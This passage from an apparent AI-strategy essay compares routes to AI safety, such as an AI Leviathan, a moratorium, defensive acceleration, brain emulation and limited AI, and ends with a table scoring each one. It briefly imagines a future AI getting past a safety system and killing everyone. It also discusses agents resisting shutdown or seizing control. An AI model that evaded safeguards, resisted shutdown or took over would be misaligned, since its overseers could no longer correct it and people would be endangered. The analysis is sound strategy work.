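One layer can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 one of these gets past the same safety system and kills everyone. They suggest *accident leveraging*, which means preparing to use any accident or near miss to build support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. This seems sensible, and near misses would be by far the best events to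 use. But they add that people who take the idea seriously may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident to licensing AI before its release, even though licensing would prevent more accidents. Choosing liability for that reason would be a mistake unless accidents are quite likely to produce a lasting ban, and the Hugging Face incident gives little reason to think they are.

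### Comparing the candidates

Some candidate theories of victory combine more than one survival story. An AI Leviathan needs two to come true, because its makers have to align it and it then has to hold everyone else at a plateau. Defensive acceleration is closest to the oversight story.

Convergence Analysis considers the AI Leviathan, the moratorium and defensive acceleration all plausible but difficult. Limited AI and emulation are better seen as intermediate steps, since neither would make the risk negligible without a further step.

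Carlsmith adds reasons not to rely too heavily on emulated people. Humans may be fairly nice by default, but they don't readily let others switch them off or change their goals. He thinks people feel safe around each other largely because no individual has the option of taking over, not because people have a record of turning that option down. Emulated people as powerful as advanced AI would have that option. He also thinks it may be easier to give an AI good motives than to make an emulation that has them.

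No candidate in the table meets all five criteria on its own. The moratorium comes closest in theory, but its weakest point is that countries may never agree to it. Some combinations, such as a moratorium that lasts until emulated researchers have solved alignment, would do better than any single candidate.

| | Does the risk become negligible? | Do options stay open? | Is it plausible? | Does it tell people what to do? | Does it hold across scenarios? |
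|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | No, it only buys time for something else | Mostly, if its makers give up their power afterwards | Doubtful, since nobody yet knows how to align a powerful AI even for one task | Partly, but nobody has publicly named a task that is both sufficient and acceptable | No, it helps only if alignment for one task comes well before alignment in general |
| AI Leviathan | Yes, if it stays aligned and nobody can evade it | Doubtful, since mistakes in building it could be permanent | Only if people can align it very well | Partly, but it leaves open who builds it and whom it serves | No, it could be disastrous if alignment is hard |
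| Emulation | Not by itself, since the emulated researchers would still have to solve alignment and get others to use the solution | Mostly, if nobody steals the emulations or copies them in huge numbers | Doubtful within a few decades, since nobody can yet emulate a worm | Yes for the brain research, but less so for what comes after | No, it comes too late if AGI arrives first and nothing delays it |
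| Moratorium | Yes, for as long as countries enforce it | Yes, since people can lift it later | Partly, since inspectors could check large chip clusters but the main powers show little sign of agreeing | Yes, a draft treaty already sets limits and inspections | Mostly, since it helps whether alignment is easy or hard, but it weakens if small computers become enough |
| Defensive acceleration | Only if defence stays ahead in every important field | Yes, since it rules out no technology for good | Partly, since governments can pay for defences but companies have little reason to put them first | Partly, since it's often unclear whether a technology will help attackers or defenders more | No, it fails if even one catastrophic weapon has no good defence |
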